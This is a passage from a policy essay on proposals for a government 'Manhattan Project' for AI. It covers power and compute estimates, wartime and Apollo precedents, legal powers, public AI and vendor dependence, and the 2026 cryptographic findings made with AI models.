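Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 GW of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Power stations above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already plan to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The project could claim that capacity, or it could enlarge a planned site such as Abilene and take power from nearby stations.

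The 7.4 GW estimate is probably much too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kW, so 27 million H100s with their cooling would draw about 38 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total would be lower. But the estimate also includes 40% utilisation in its power assumptions, and apparently multiplies both computing speed and electricity use by 40%. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic still draws most of its rated power. Without that factor in the power calculation, the project needs about 18.5 GW. The Energy Department's plans for Solstice, with 200 MW for 100,000 Blackwell chips, imply about 24 GW for the same computing.

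If the project needed 18.5 GW, the new gas plants would cover less than half of its demand. Enlarging the Abilene site would take about a tenth of Texas's generating capacity, compared with less than 3% under the lower figure. Power would therefore limit such a project sooner than the estimate suggests.

The plan also depends on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating. Berg and Ho add that the government can use the act to requisition electricity supplies. This is doubtful, because Congress let the act's original authority to requisition property lapse in 1953, though the president can still allocate scarce materials and facilities. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical account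 from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how presidents of both parties have kept widening what counts as national defence. A government might therefore manage to redirect electricity in practice, but a company that lost its supply would probably sue.

### What has changed by late 2026

The capital spending projected for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 is around 2% of US GDP, more than twice Apollo's share, though some of it is for sites abroad. A government with an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year would be a large customer in this market but would not dominate it.

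A national project can no longer finish the training run by the end of 2027, because a 100-day run would have to start in late September 2027 and nobody has begun to build the machine. The largest company site in November 2026 had the equivalent of a little over a million H100s. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could do about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a thirtieth of the target. If the largest site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will reach the equivalent of 27 million H100s in about the middle of 2029.

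It is also less clear that anyone would want a run of that size. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, so this run would be at least 2,000 times as large. At twenty tokens per weight, it would train a model with about 41 trillion weights on some 800 trillion tokens, over 50 times as much text as Switzerland's Apertus was trained on. The estimate covers chips and electricity, but not where the data would come from.

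Berg and Ho also assume ample money and political support, and they don't consider who would do the work. They concede that developers have to test each jump in scale before making the next, which takes time that more funding can't eliminate. Their figure is best read as an upper limit set by hardware, and they say it is neither a forecast nor a recommendation.

### How Manhattan and Apollo worked

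The US government was slow to pursue the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The Army then took charge under General Leslie Groves. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper by an Army general and a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Army acquired land, arranged power and water, guarded the sites and built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years.

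Contractors did much of the technical work in both projects. In the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. In Apollo, NASA set the requirements and oversaw the design, while Boeing, North American Aviation, Grumman and thousands of smaller firms employed most of the roughly 400,000 people involved.

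Both projects relied on contractors, so neither is a precedent for a government that does everything itself. But those contractors gave up little by helping, because DuPont had no plutonium business to protect and no company was selling trips to the moon. Nor could a physicist earn five times as much doing the same work for another employer. An AI project would have to hire companies that already sell the product and compete with each other, and every chip and researcher it took would have a profitable use elsewhere. The historian Adam Tooze argued in the *Financial Times* in October 2026 that the Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, whereas AI came out of private search engines and advertising, after research budgets had moved from governments to companies.

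The Manhattan and Apollo projects also had fixed targets. Physics determined how much plutonium or uranium a bomb needed, and the moon was no harder to reach in 1969 than in 1961. Delay would have mattered, but a late bomb would still have worked. A ministry that takes two years to match Claude Fable 5.2 will have the equivalent of a two-year-old model. It could avoid this problem by aiming for a fixed ability, such as checking a reactor design, regardless of how its model ranks against others.

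### The main proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, its highest priority for orders.

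A DX rating would give the government priority for chips, electrical transformers and even access to models, but would not let it seize a company. The commission's recommendation made the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI respectable in Washington, but Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, criticises the commission for giving no reasons. Ball found no mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project anywhere else in the report, which is nearly 800 pages long.

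Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the state, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. His arguments for such a project are that no company can keep its weights from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, that an elected government rather than a chief executive should command something as powerful as AGI, and that competing firms will cut corners on safety. He presents the project mainly as a forecast, and he doubts that the government will run it well.

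Harris and Harris (2025) concentrate on security in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One soldier thought that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site, and its security chief expected repairs to take at least six months. The cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to block. Harris and Harris also warn that Chinese factories make many of the transformers and other parts, and that specialists consider the links between campuses too exposed for a training run spread over several sites. They withheld many details and most of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the more alarming claims, such as that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The weaknesses in supply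 and physical protection are easier to believe because they follow from who makes the parts and how the sites are built.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as the model. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former diplomat. They argue that AGI will be more like electricity than like a bomb, so a country gains most by using it widely, and secrecy would cost the technology the public's trust. Their programme would:

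- spread AI skills and tools through small businesses and schools
- fund civilian uses such as health care
- support technical approaches that companies neglect
- pay for safety and security research
- collect new kinds of data, including records of how experts solve problems
- expand electricity supply
- negotiate with China to avoid a dangerous race

Kantor and Whalley found only modest local effects from NASA's spending, which weakens Apollo as an economic precedent. But the case for spreading AI widely does not depend on the value of Apollo's spin-offs.

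### Objections and replies

A national project would need the same few hundred researchers that AI companies depend on, and hiring them away would weaken the companies whose models the government uses in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's merger would avoid this by moving whole teams at once, and under a contract the staff could stay on the company's payroll, as DuPont's engineers did. Neither arrangement settles what would happen to foreign staff, which is one of Ball's unanswered questions. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and some researchers would refuse these conditions. The wartime record shows both the value and the risk of employing foreign-born scientists. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in 1942, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet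 Union.

Critics also expect a government to buy and build too slowly. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including people inside government, thought it would run such a project badly from day to day. They would therefore limit officials to high-level supervision and to overseeing security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would keep funding the models in return for some of the profits, and Congress would provide money that does not expire at the end of each year. Groves showed that a government can build very fast, but he did so during a world war. Priority ratings are a partial substitute for wartime conditions, but they shorten the government's wait for a transformer by making another customer wait longer, and that customer may be the AI company that the project relies on.

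China would notice a project that uses more electricity than a large city. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not hide it, and they expect China to speed up its own work and sabotage the American site. Harris and Harris reply that private companies are already provoking the same reaction. This only partly answers the objection, because they also want the project to include offensive operations to slow China down, which a commercial data centre does not conduct. Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose an open race to build. They say China's yearly expansion of power generation is five times as large as that of the United States.

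The hardest objection is about who would control the result. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and military law more than a company's board, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a US president can already order a nuclear launch alone, and that the heads of AI companies now make comparable decisions about releasing models. Moving control from a chief executive to a president does not by itself spread it more widely. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want several people to approve major decisions, and researchers to have a protected way of reporting problems to overseers.

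Those safeguards could help, but a merger into a single national laboratory would also remove an existing one, the ability of the government and the developer to stop working with each other. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it could drop Claude, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers.

### Building a capability or taking one over

A government can create a new team that learns to train frontier models, or it can gain control of a team that already trains them. The Manhattan and Apollo projects created something new. Most of the AI proposals named after them would have the government take over what companies have built, or would not produce a model at all.

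Three other proposals give the state very different roles. A CSIS paper proposes that the Army help build and guard private AI sites. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student journal article from the Alexander Hamilton Society, proposes a consortium modelled on SEMATECH, in which fourteen American chip makers and the Pentagon shared research costs from 1987. The new consortium would arrange power, computing and basic research, but could not develop its own AGI products. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), calls for the state to expropriate the AI companies.

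| Proposal | Who would train the models | New capability or takeover |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | existing companies | takeover by contract, with priority orders |
| Aschenbrenner | merged companies | takeover by contract, under heavy pressure |
| Harris and Harris | existing companies, under supervision | takeover by contract |
| Berg and Ho's scenario | one project with pooled private chips | takeover, plus new power and chips |
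| Ackerman | confiscated companies | takeover by ownership |
| Chessen and Martell | not specified | new research, data and energy supply |
| Alexander Hamilton Society | competing companies | new shared facilities, no model |
| CSIS | existing companies | neither, only construction and protection |

"Takeover by contract" covers arrangements with very different degrees of government control. Under the commission's plan, a company could at least in principle turn the government down, while a laboratory in Aschenbrenner's joint venture would hardly remain a private firm.

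The US government moved towards compulsion in 2026. The Defense Production Act was part of the background to the Pentagon's February ultimatum to Anthropic, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), although the Pentagon eventually used the supply-chain label instead. At the end of September, the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Days later, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). One of its members, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, has threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs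 Don’t Cooperate*.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's unpublished framework for AI models as de facto licensing. Voluntary agreements under official pressure fit Aschenbrenner's forecast, but nobody has merged the laboratories, and the task force does not train models. These powers let officials restrict or delay a model but do not enable the government to build one.

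Government ownership would go furthest and meet the most legal resistance. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, notes that the Pentagon has bought shares in key suppliers without stating a legal basis, and finds the likely justifications weak. Outright seizure is harder because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes.

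A government that overcame those obstacles to a takeover would immediately have a frontier model, along with the chips and code behind it. But the staff could still leave, and if enough of them did, the government would be little better off than one that had downloaded an open-weight model. Very few countries have the option of a takeover, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Switzerland and South Korea, for example, have no domestic frontier company to contract with, compel or buy.

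## Whether large training runs will follow the path of the internet

A government might also pay for large training runs in the hope of repeating the internet's history. The state would do the expensive early work, and companies would then turn it into an industry. That hope rests on four premises:

1. Companies will not yet pay for the work themselves.
2. Public machines are ahead of private ones, so public researchers meet the hard problems first.
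3. Public researchers publish enough for others to build on.
4. Companies then create markets that did not exist before.

The early internet fits these premises fairly well, because no company was paying for an open network that connected everyone else's. Several companies did build networks of their own, so Scientific American goes too far in claiming that no private company could have developed the internet.

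### Applying the premises to training runs

Companies already pay for frontier training, so a public run would duplicate work that investors are eager to fund.

Public machines have also lost their lead, but it did not lead to frontier models even while it lasted. Summit was the world's fastest known AI machine in 2019. The next year OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

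6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the US government's Summit supercomputer could have trained GPT-3, the most important language model of its time, in three and a half days. OpenAI trained it on a Microsoft cluster instead. No public laboratory had a team that both wanted to try it and could have taken over the machine.

If a state model did reach the frontier, releasing it openly would be a problem. A defence ministry would probably classify the weights. An energy department would have more freedom to publish them, but the best models can now break into well-defended computer networks, and anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards. The state might still publish its methods, and staff who left would take their skills to other employers. Companies would benefit less from this than they did from TCP/IP, because they already have better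 methods and more experienced staff.

The last premise is only partly true. The main markets for AI already exist, so a public model would create new markets mainly where companies see too few customers, as Apertus has done for Romansh. A free public model could also help small firms that can't afford to train their own, though they can already download Kimi or Ergo.

### Earlier work fits better

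The same premises give different answers for research that is further from a finished product.

| Premise | Frontier training run | New kind of chip | Training methods | Scientific data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies won't yet pay | no | yes, if no market exists | no, but they keep many results secret | yes |
| Public bodies are ahead | no | no, but they can test prototypes | sometimes | often |
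| Others can use the results | unlikely at the frontier | depends on the contract | yes | yes, unless secret |
| Companies build new markets | mostly too late | possible | they improve existing products | yes, slowly |

Scientific data fits the internet precedent best. Biologists spent half a century filling the public archive of protein structures that Google DeepMind used to build AlphaFold. The archive's rough estimate is $100,000 per structure, so repeating the work for some 200,000 structures would cost about $20 billion. No company would have paid for it in 1971, when nobody knew what the archive would be worth.

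The public contribution to training methods is mainly published research. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, a faster way to run the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. The usual program wrote a large table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fastest memory, and gives the same answer. AI developers soon adopted it widely. Its funders included the National Science Foundation and US military research offices, and the team needed only a few GPUs.

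Chips are a harder case. A state can pay for a design with no buyers yet, such as one for the low-energy scientific computers that Dongarra and colleagues want, but the state needs a manufacturer, which will usually keep the rights. Companies will also fund a promising design once they expect AI developers to buy it.

### Mazzucato and her critics

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, the economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the best-known general case that the state takes the early risk. She argues that governments not only provide schools, laws and basic science but also choose new fields before companies see the potential, and pay for the most uncertain phase of research. For example, a National Science Foundation grant supported the search algorithm behind Google, and British public laboratories discovered antibodies that became a foundation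 of biotechnology. Venture capitalists invested later, when much of the risk had gone, and took most of the profit.

She expanded the pamphlet into a 2013 book, also called *The Entrepreneurial State*, which is known for tracing the iPhone's main technologies, including GPS and the touch screen, to public funding.

*The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026) extends the argument to AI. DARPA funded speech recognition in the 1970s, when there was no product to sell, and Mazzucato says the resulting systems recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary almost as well as people do. Her comparison is generous, because the most successful system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, accepted only sentences that followed a restricted grammar. But her main point holds, since DARPA paid for the work decades before phones had voice assistants.

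Mazzucato also wants the public to share in the profits. In 2009 the Energy Department backed loans of $465 million to Tesla and about $500 million to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later. The department would have received three million Tesla shares only if Tesla had failed, and she would have reversed that condition. She puts Tesla's share price in 2013 at $258 to $479, which would have made the stake worth at least $770 million, but the shares stayed below $200 all year. At about $90, the price when Tesla repaid its loan that May, the stake would have been worth $270 million, which is still a large sum and roughly half of the loan the department had backed for Solyndra.

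Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, replies that public money was often involved in inventions it was not intended to produce. Government spending grew from about 10% of GDP to more than 40% in most Western democracies during the twentieth century, so it would be surprising if none of it had reached future industries. Britain industrialised when its government spent little on anything but defence and war debts, and private companies built the first railways. He also quotes the economic historian Price Fishback, who thinks military funding was sufficient to develop the internet's early technology but arguably not necessary.

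Mingardi's point about the size of government is a good reason to distrust lists of successes, but it does not affect studies that compare similar firms or places with different amounts of funding. He is also wrong to credit Cisco, as a private business, with developing the TCP/IP router for ARPANET. ARPANET was using TCP/IP by 1983. Two Stanford employees founded Cisco the next year and built its first routers on software written at the university.

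Mingardi later wrote *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) with the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. They compare the Pentagon to Columbus, who set out for the East Indies and found the West Indies. They argue that nobody in government had imagined the commercial internet, so nobody can claim to have directed research towards it. In an IMF profile of Mazzucato (2020), the economist Arthur Diamond says that officials also lack the detailed knowledge to follow hunches towards a breakthrough.

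The Columbus comparison weakens Mazzucato's idea of direction but not the case for public funding, because a voyage can be worth funding even if it reaches a different continent from the one it set out to find. Diamond's objection fits Japan's Fifth Generation project better than ARPA's early programmes. Mingardi partly concedes this, noting that the military controlled the work loosely and encouraged researchers to share their results.

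Nesta, a British innovation foundation, takes a middle position. It finds Mazzucato's evidence on the early stages of invention striking but objects that innovation includes much more. For example, public money backed touch screens and hard drives, but Apple still had to make a phone that people wanted.

Neither side's argument supports a public frontier training run. Mazzucato wants the state to take risks that companies avoid, and companies are already taking this one. McCloskey and Mingardi doubt that officials can choose where innovation should go, and a frontier run has a very specific goal. Mazzucato's argument does support public funding for early research, and asking companies for something in return when they use public data or laboratories. The Energy Department's agreement with Arcee is a partial example of such an exchange, since Arcee has promised to release the weights.

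### Public capacity without a lead

A state may also want its own AI staff and machines so that it depends less on companies, even if it never leads the field. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the US military depended on companies long before AI. During the Second World War, government planners allocated materials and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s, the Pentagon increasingly left the development of technology to contractors, expecting competition to make it cheaper and faster. When defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, the contractors merged into a few large firms, and costs did not fall.

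The main example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting project. Google was the Pentagon's chief partner until it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then took over the contract. The public paid to develop the resulting system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The system contains data from military sensors and data brokers, along with the tools that turn the data into recommendations. The military would therefore still depend on Palantir if it replaced Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven.

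The military had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Toh and Mullins doubt that the Pentagon has freed itself from the company's technology, but the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March. Their proposal does not depend on whether they are right about this. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee parts of its AI systems, especially the data, and to accept higher costs at first. The government would still buy commercial technology, and they do not ask the Pentagon to train a frontier model.

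Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, go further. By "public AI" they mean two things. The government would own and run some of its own data centres, datasets and models, and it would regulate private AI companies somewhat like railways or telephone networks. A cloud company could not favour its own models over a rival's, for example. They give several reasons for the public part:

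- A government with an alternative can refuse a supplier's price or conditions.
- Public staff can work on problems that make little money, such as veterans' benefits or AI safety.
- Officials who build AI systems themselves are better at judging what vendors offer.
- Congress, the courts and the press can hold public developers to account.

Sitaraman and Pascal respond to the objection that public AI would be expensive and redundant by arguing that it would exist alongside private AI, and that building up a capable government is worthwhile in itself. They cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet as evidence that the state can do it, but none of those projects had to outbid an existing industry for staff.

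Lockwood's main complaint in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) is also about staffing. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked on government machines and in the AI industry, says there are no "affordable" mission-driven AI experts to hire. He argues that good people need competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers, and that those the government trains will get better offers elsewhere. He also thinks Sitaraman and Pascal overlook the national laboratories, which have worked with computer makers for decades without making their own chips, and the free software that companies and universities already develop together.

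Lockwood was less convincing on the risk that a vendor might withhold its product over a political disagreement. He asked when a major technology firm had ever done so, but Google had left Maven six years earlier. In 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its terms, although the Pentagon, not Anthropic, ended the relationship.

In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026) draws a broader lesson from that dispute. He calls for open models that the government can inspect, change and use without a company's permission, perhaps with the government leading their development. He says that America builds its own ships and designs its own weapons and should treat AI the same way. But private shipyards build the US Navy's ships and contractors design most of its weapons, so the comparison better supports detailed contracts and officials who understand the product.

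### Buying from several vendors

Governments could reduce their dependence more cheaply by buying from several competing companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the leading developers are in a weak position because customers can switch models instantly. If so, no single developer can demand much from a government.

A programmer can switch models by changing one line of code, but the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. A ministry can make its next switch faster by owning the software that connects models to its data and keeping its own tests to run on each new model, neither of which requires it to train anything. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that open standards also help. Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites already run on systems derived from Linux, which no single vendor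 controls.

Several vendors protect a ministry much less against a problem that affects them all. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But if there is also a 3% chance each year of a shared problem, such as a chip shortage or a use that every company refuses, the ministry could lose all three in at least 3% of years, about thirty times as often. A chip shortage is a serious worry because, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, the suppliers to AI developers are monopolists. Training its own model would not protect the ministry from a shortage, because the model would require the same chips.

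An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines is a better reserve, because no vendor can withdraw it. Keeping such a model working takes perhaps a few dozen engineers, who are far easier to hire than a team that can train a frontier model. For most countries, using several vendors and maintaining a reserve would provide most of the independence that Toh and Mullins want, at a small fraction of the cost of frontier training. Vendors would still decide what the best models refuse to do, and a state that can't accept this has a stronger reason to spend more.

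### Companies now supply public science

Public agencies supplied the early internet's network and companies later built on it, whereas companies increasingly supply the AI models and computing that public researchers use. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme, gives academics access to computing and data, some of it contributed by companies. Sitaraman and Pascal criticise the programme as not truly public because of these contributions. The Genesis Mission relies on companies in the same way.

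Other governments have chosen different mixtures. The OECD lists public computing programmes in Europe, Canada and India. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and the policy analyst Karun Parek found four common approaches in nine case studies: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, "state-corporate fusion" and public options.

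Company support can last while both sides gain from it. IBM and MCI were generous to NSFNET while they were still learning from it. AI companies gain future customers and political goodwill from helping scientists, but those gains shrink when most scientists already use their products. Donating computing also costs a company little when its chips are idle, but it loses sales if paying customers are waiting to use them.

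National laboratories have more to offer in return for company support than most universities. They have experimental data, hard problems whose answers specialists can check, and rare equipment such as particle accelerators. Companies want these to improve their models, so their support for the laboratories will probably last longer than free access for historians or economists. An agency can prepare for the end of company support by keeping its data and software in forms that work with any vendor, and by setting aside money to buy the access researchers come to rely on, as NSF did for the regional networks.

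### Cryptography then and now

Cryptography offers a way to compare what states and outsiders know, because intelligence agencies have worked on it for a century and it has clear mathematical results.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, each person has one key to publish and another to keep secret. RSA is the best-known method. In a tiny example, Alice multiplies two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55, along with the number 3. To send her the message 2, Bob calculates 2³ = 8. Alice raises 8 to her private power, 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. She can work out the 27 because she knows the primes. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to do the same for the product of two well-chosen primes hundreds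 of digits long.

British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography first. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis proposed the idea by 1970, and Cocks found a close relative of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. According to a Department of Defense profile of the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, he and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this work when they introduced public-key cryptography in 1976. RSA followed in 1977.

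The British were only a few years ahead, and they overlooked much of what their discovery could do. Schneier explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that they did not see public-key encryption as a way to distribute keys and did not think of digital signatures. A signature uses the keys in the reverse order from encryption. Alice applies her private key to a document, and anyone can check the result with her public key. Armies had less need for this than businesses dealing with strangers. By the time GCHQ revealed its work, web browsers were already using RSA to protect online payments.

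The National Science Foundation supported both American teams, so public money paid for the open discoveries as well as the secret one. Only the published work led to an industry. This is good evidence for the premise about openness and suggests that a secret state model could be years ahead and still do nothing for the wider economy.

In 2026, companies told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found while testing AI models. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company published both attacks because neither threatened systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography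 that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government, restricted access and withheld their methods. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The NSA also tried to slow the companies down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens this effort to a secret regulatory regime.

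Companies do not necessarily know more about codes than the NSA does, because the agency may have known of the weaknesses already and said nothing. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful method for attacking ciphers, and they kept it quiet for years after discussions with the NSA, which apparently knew of it too. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. Now two companies using general-purpose models have independently made important discoveries within months. An agency can no longer assume that it will have years to prepare before outsiders catch up.

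### Public roles that don't need a frontier model

Even if the state never trains a frontier model, it has good reasons to fund early research, especially when companies would keep the results secret or have to wait too long for a profit. Much of this research, such as the work on FlashAttention, needs little computing power.

Universities need shared computing because they train the people companies and ministries later hire, and because someone outside the companies should be able to repeat published experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 4,000 chips for a year costs about $70 million, less than an eighth of the price of El Capitan. That would give 400 research groups ten chips each. A few larger allocations would still be useful for projects like Apertus.

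Independent evaluation matters because developers have an interest in good results. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government needs to build frontier models itself for safety research. But governments can do much of this work without building their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' most capable models and has never trained a competing one. The institute can study how such a model behaves, but it can't change the training data and retrain the model to find out why. Researchers can run many of those experiments on smaller open models. The larger weakness of relying on companies' models is that access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it. A legal right to test would fix that for less money than building a public frontier model.

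Security is the role that companies are least able to take over. Only a government can share classified warnings, use spies to learn who is trying to steal a model's weights, or order its agencies to replace vulnerable cryptography. It can also organise work that others do. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited researchers everywhere to propose cryptography that would resist quantum computers, and to attack each other's proposals. In 2022 two Belgian academics broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2024, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported do not affect them.

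NIST is better placed than the NSA to run such a contest. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it can gain from keeping a weakness secret.
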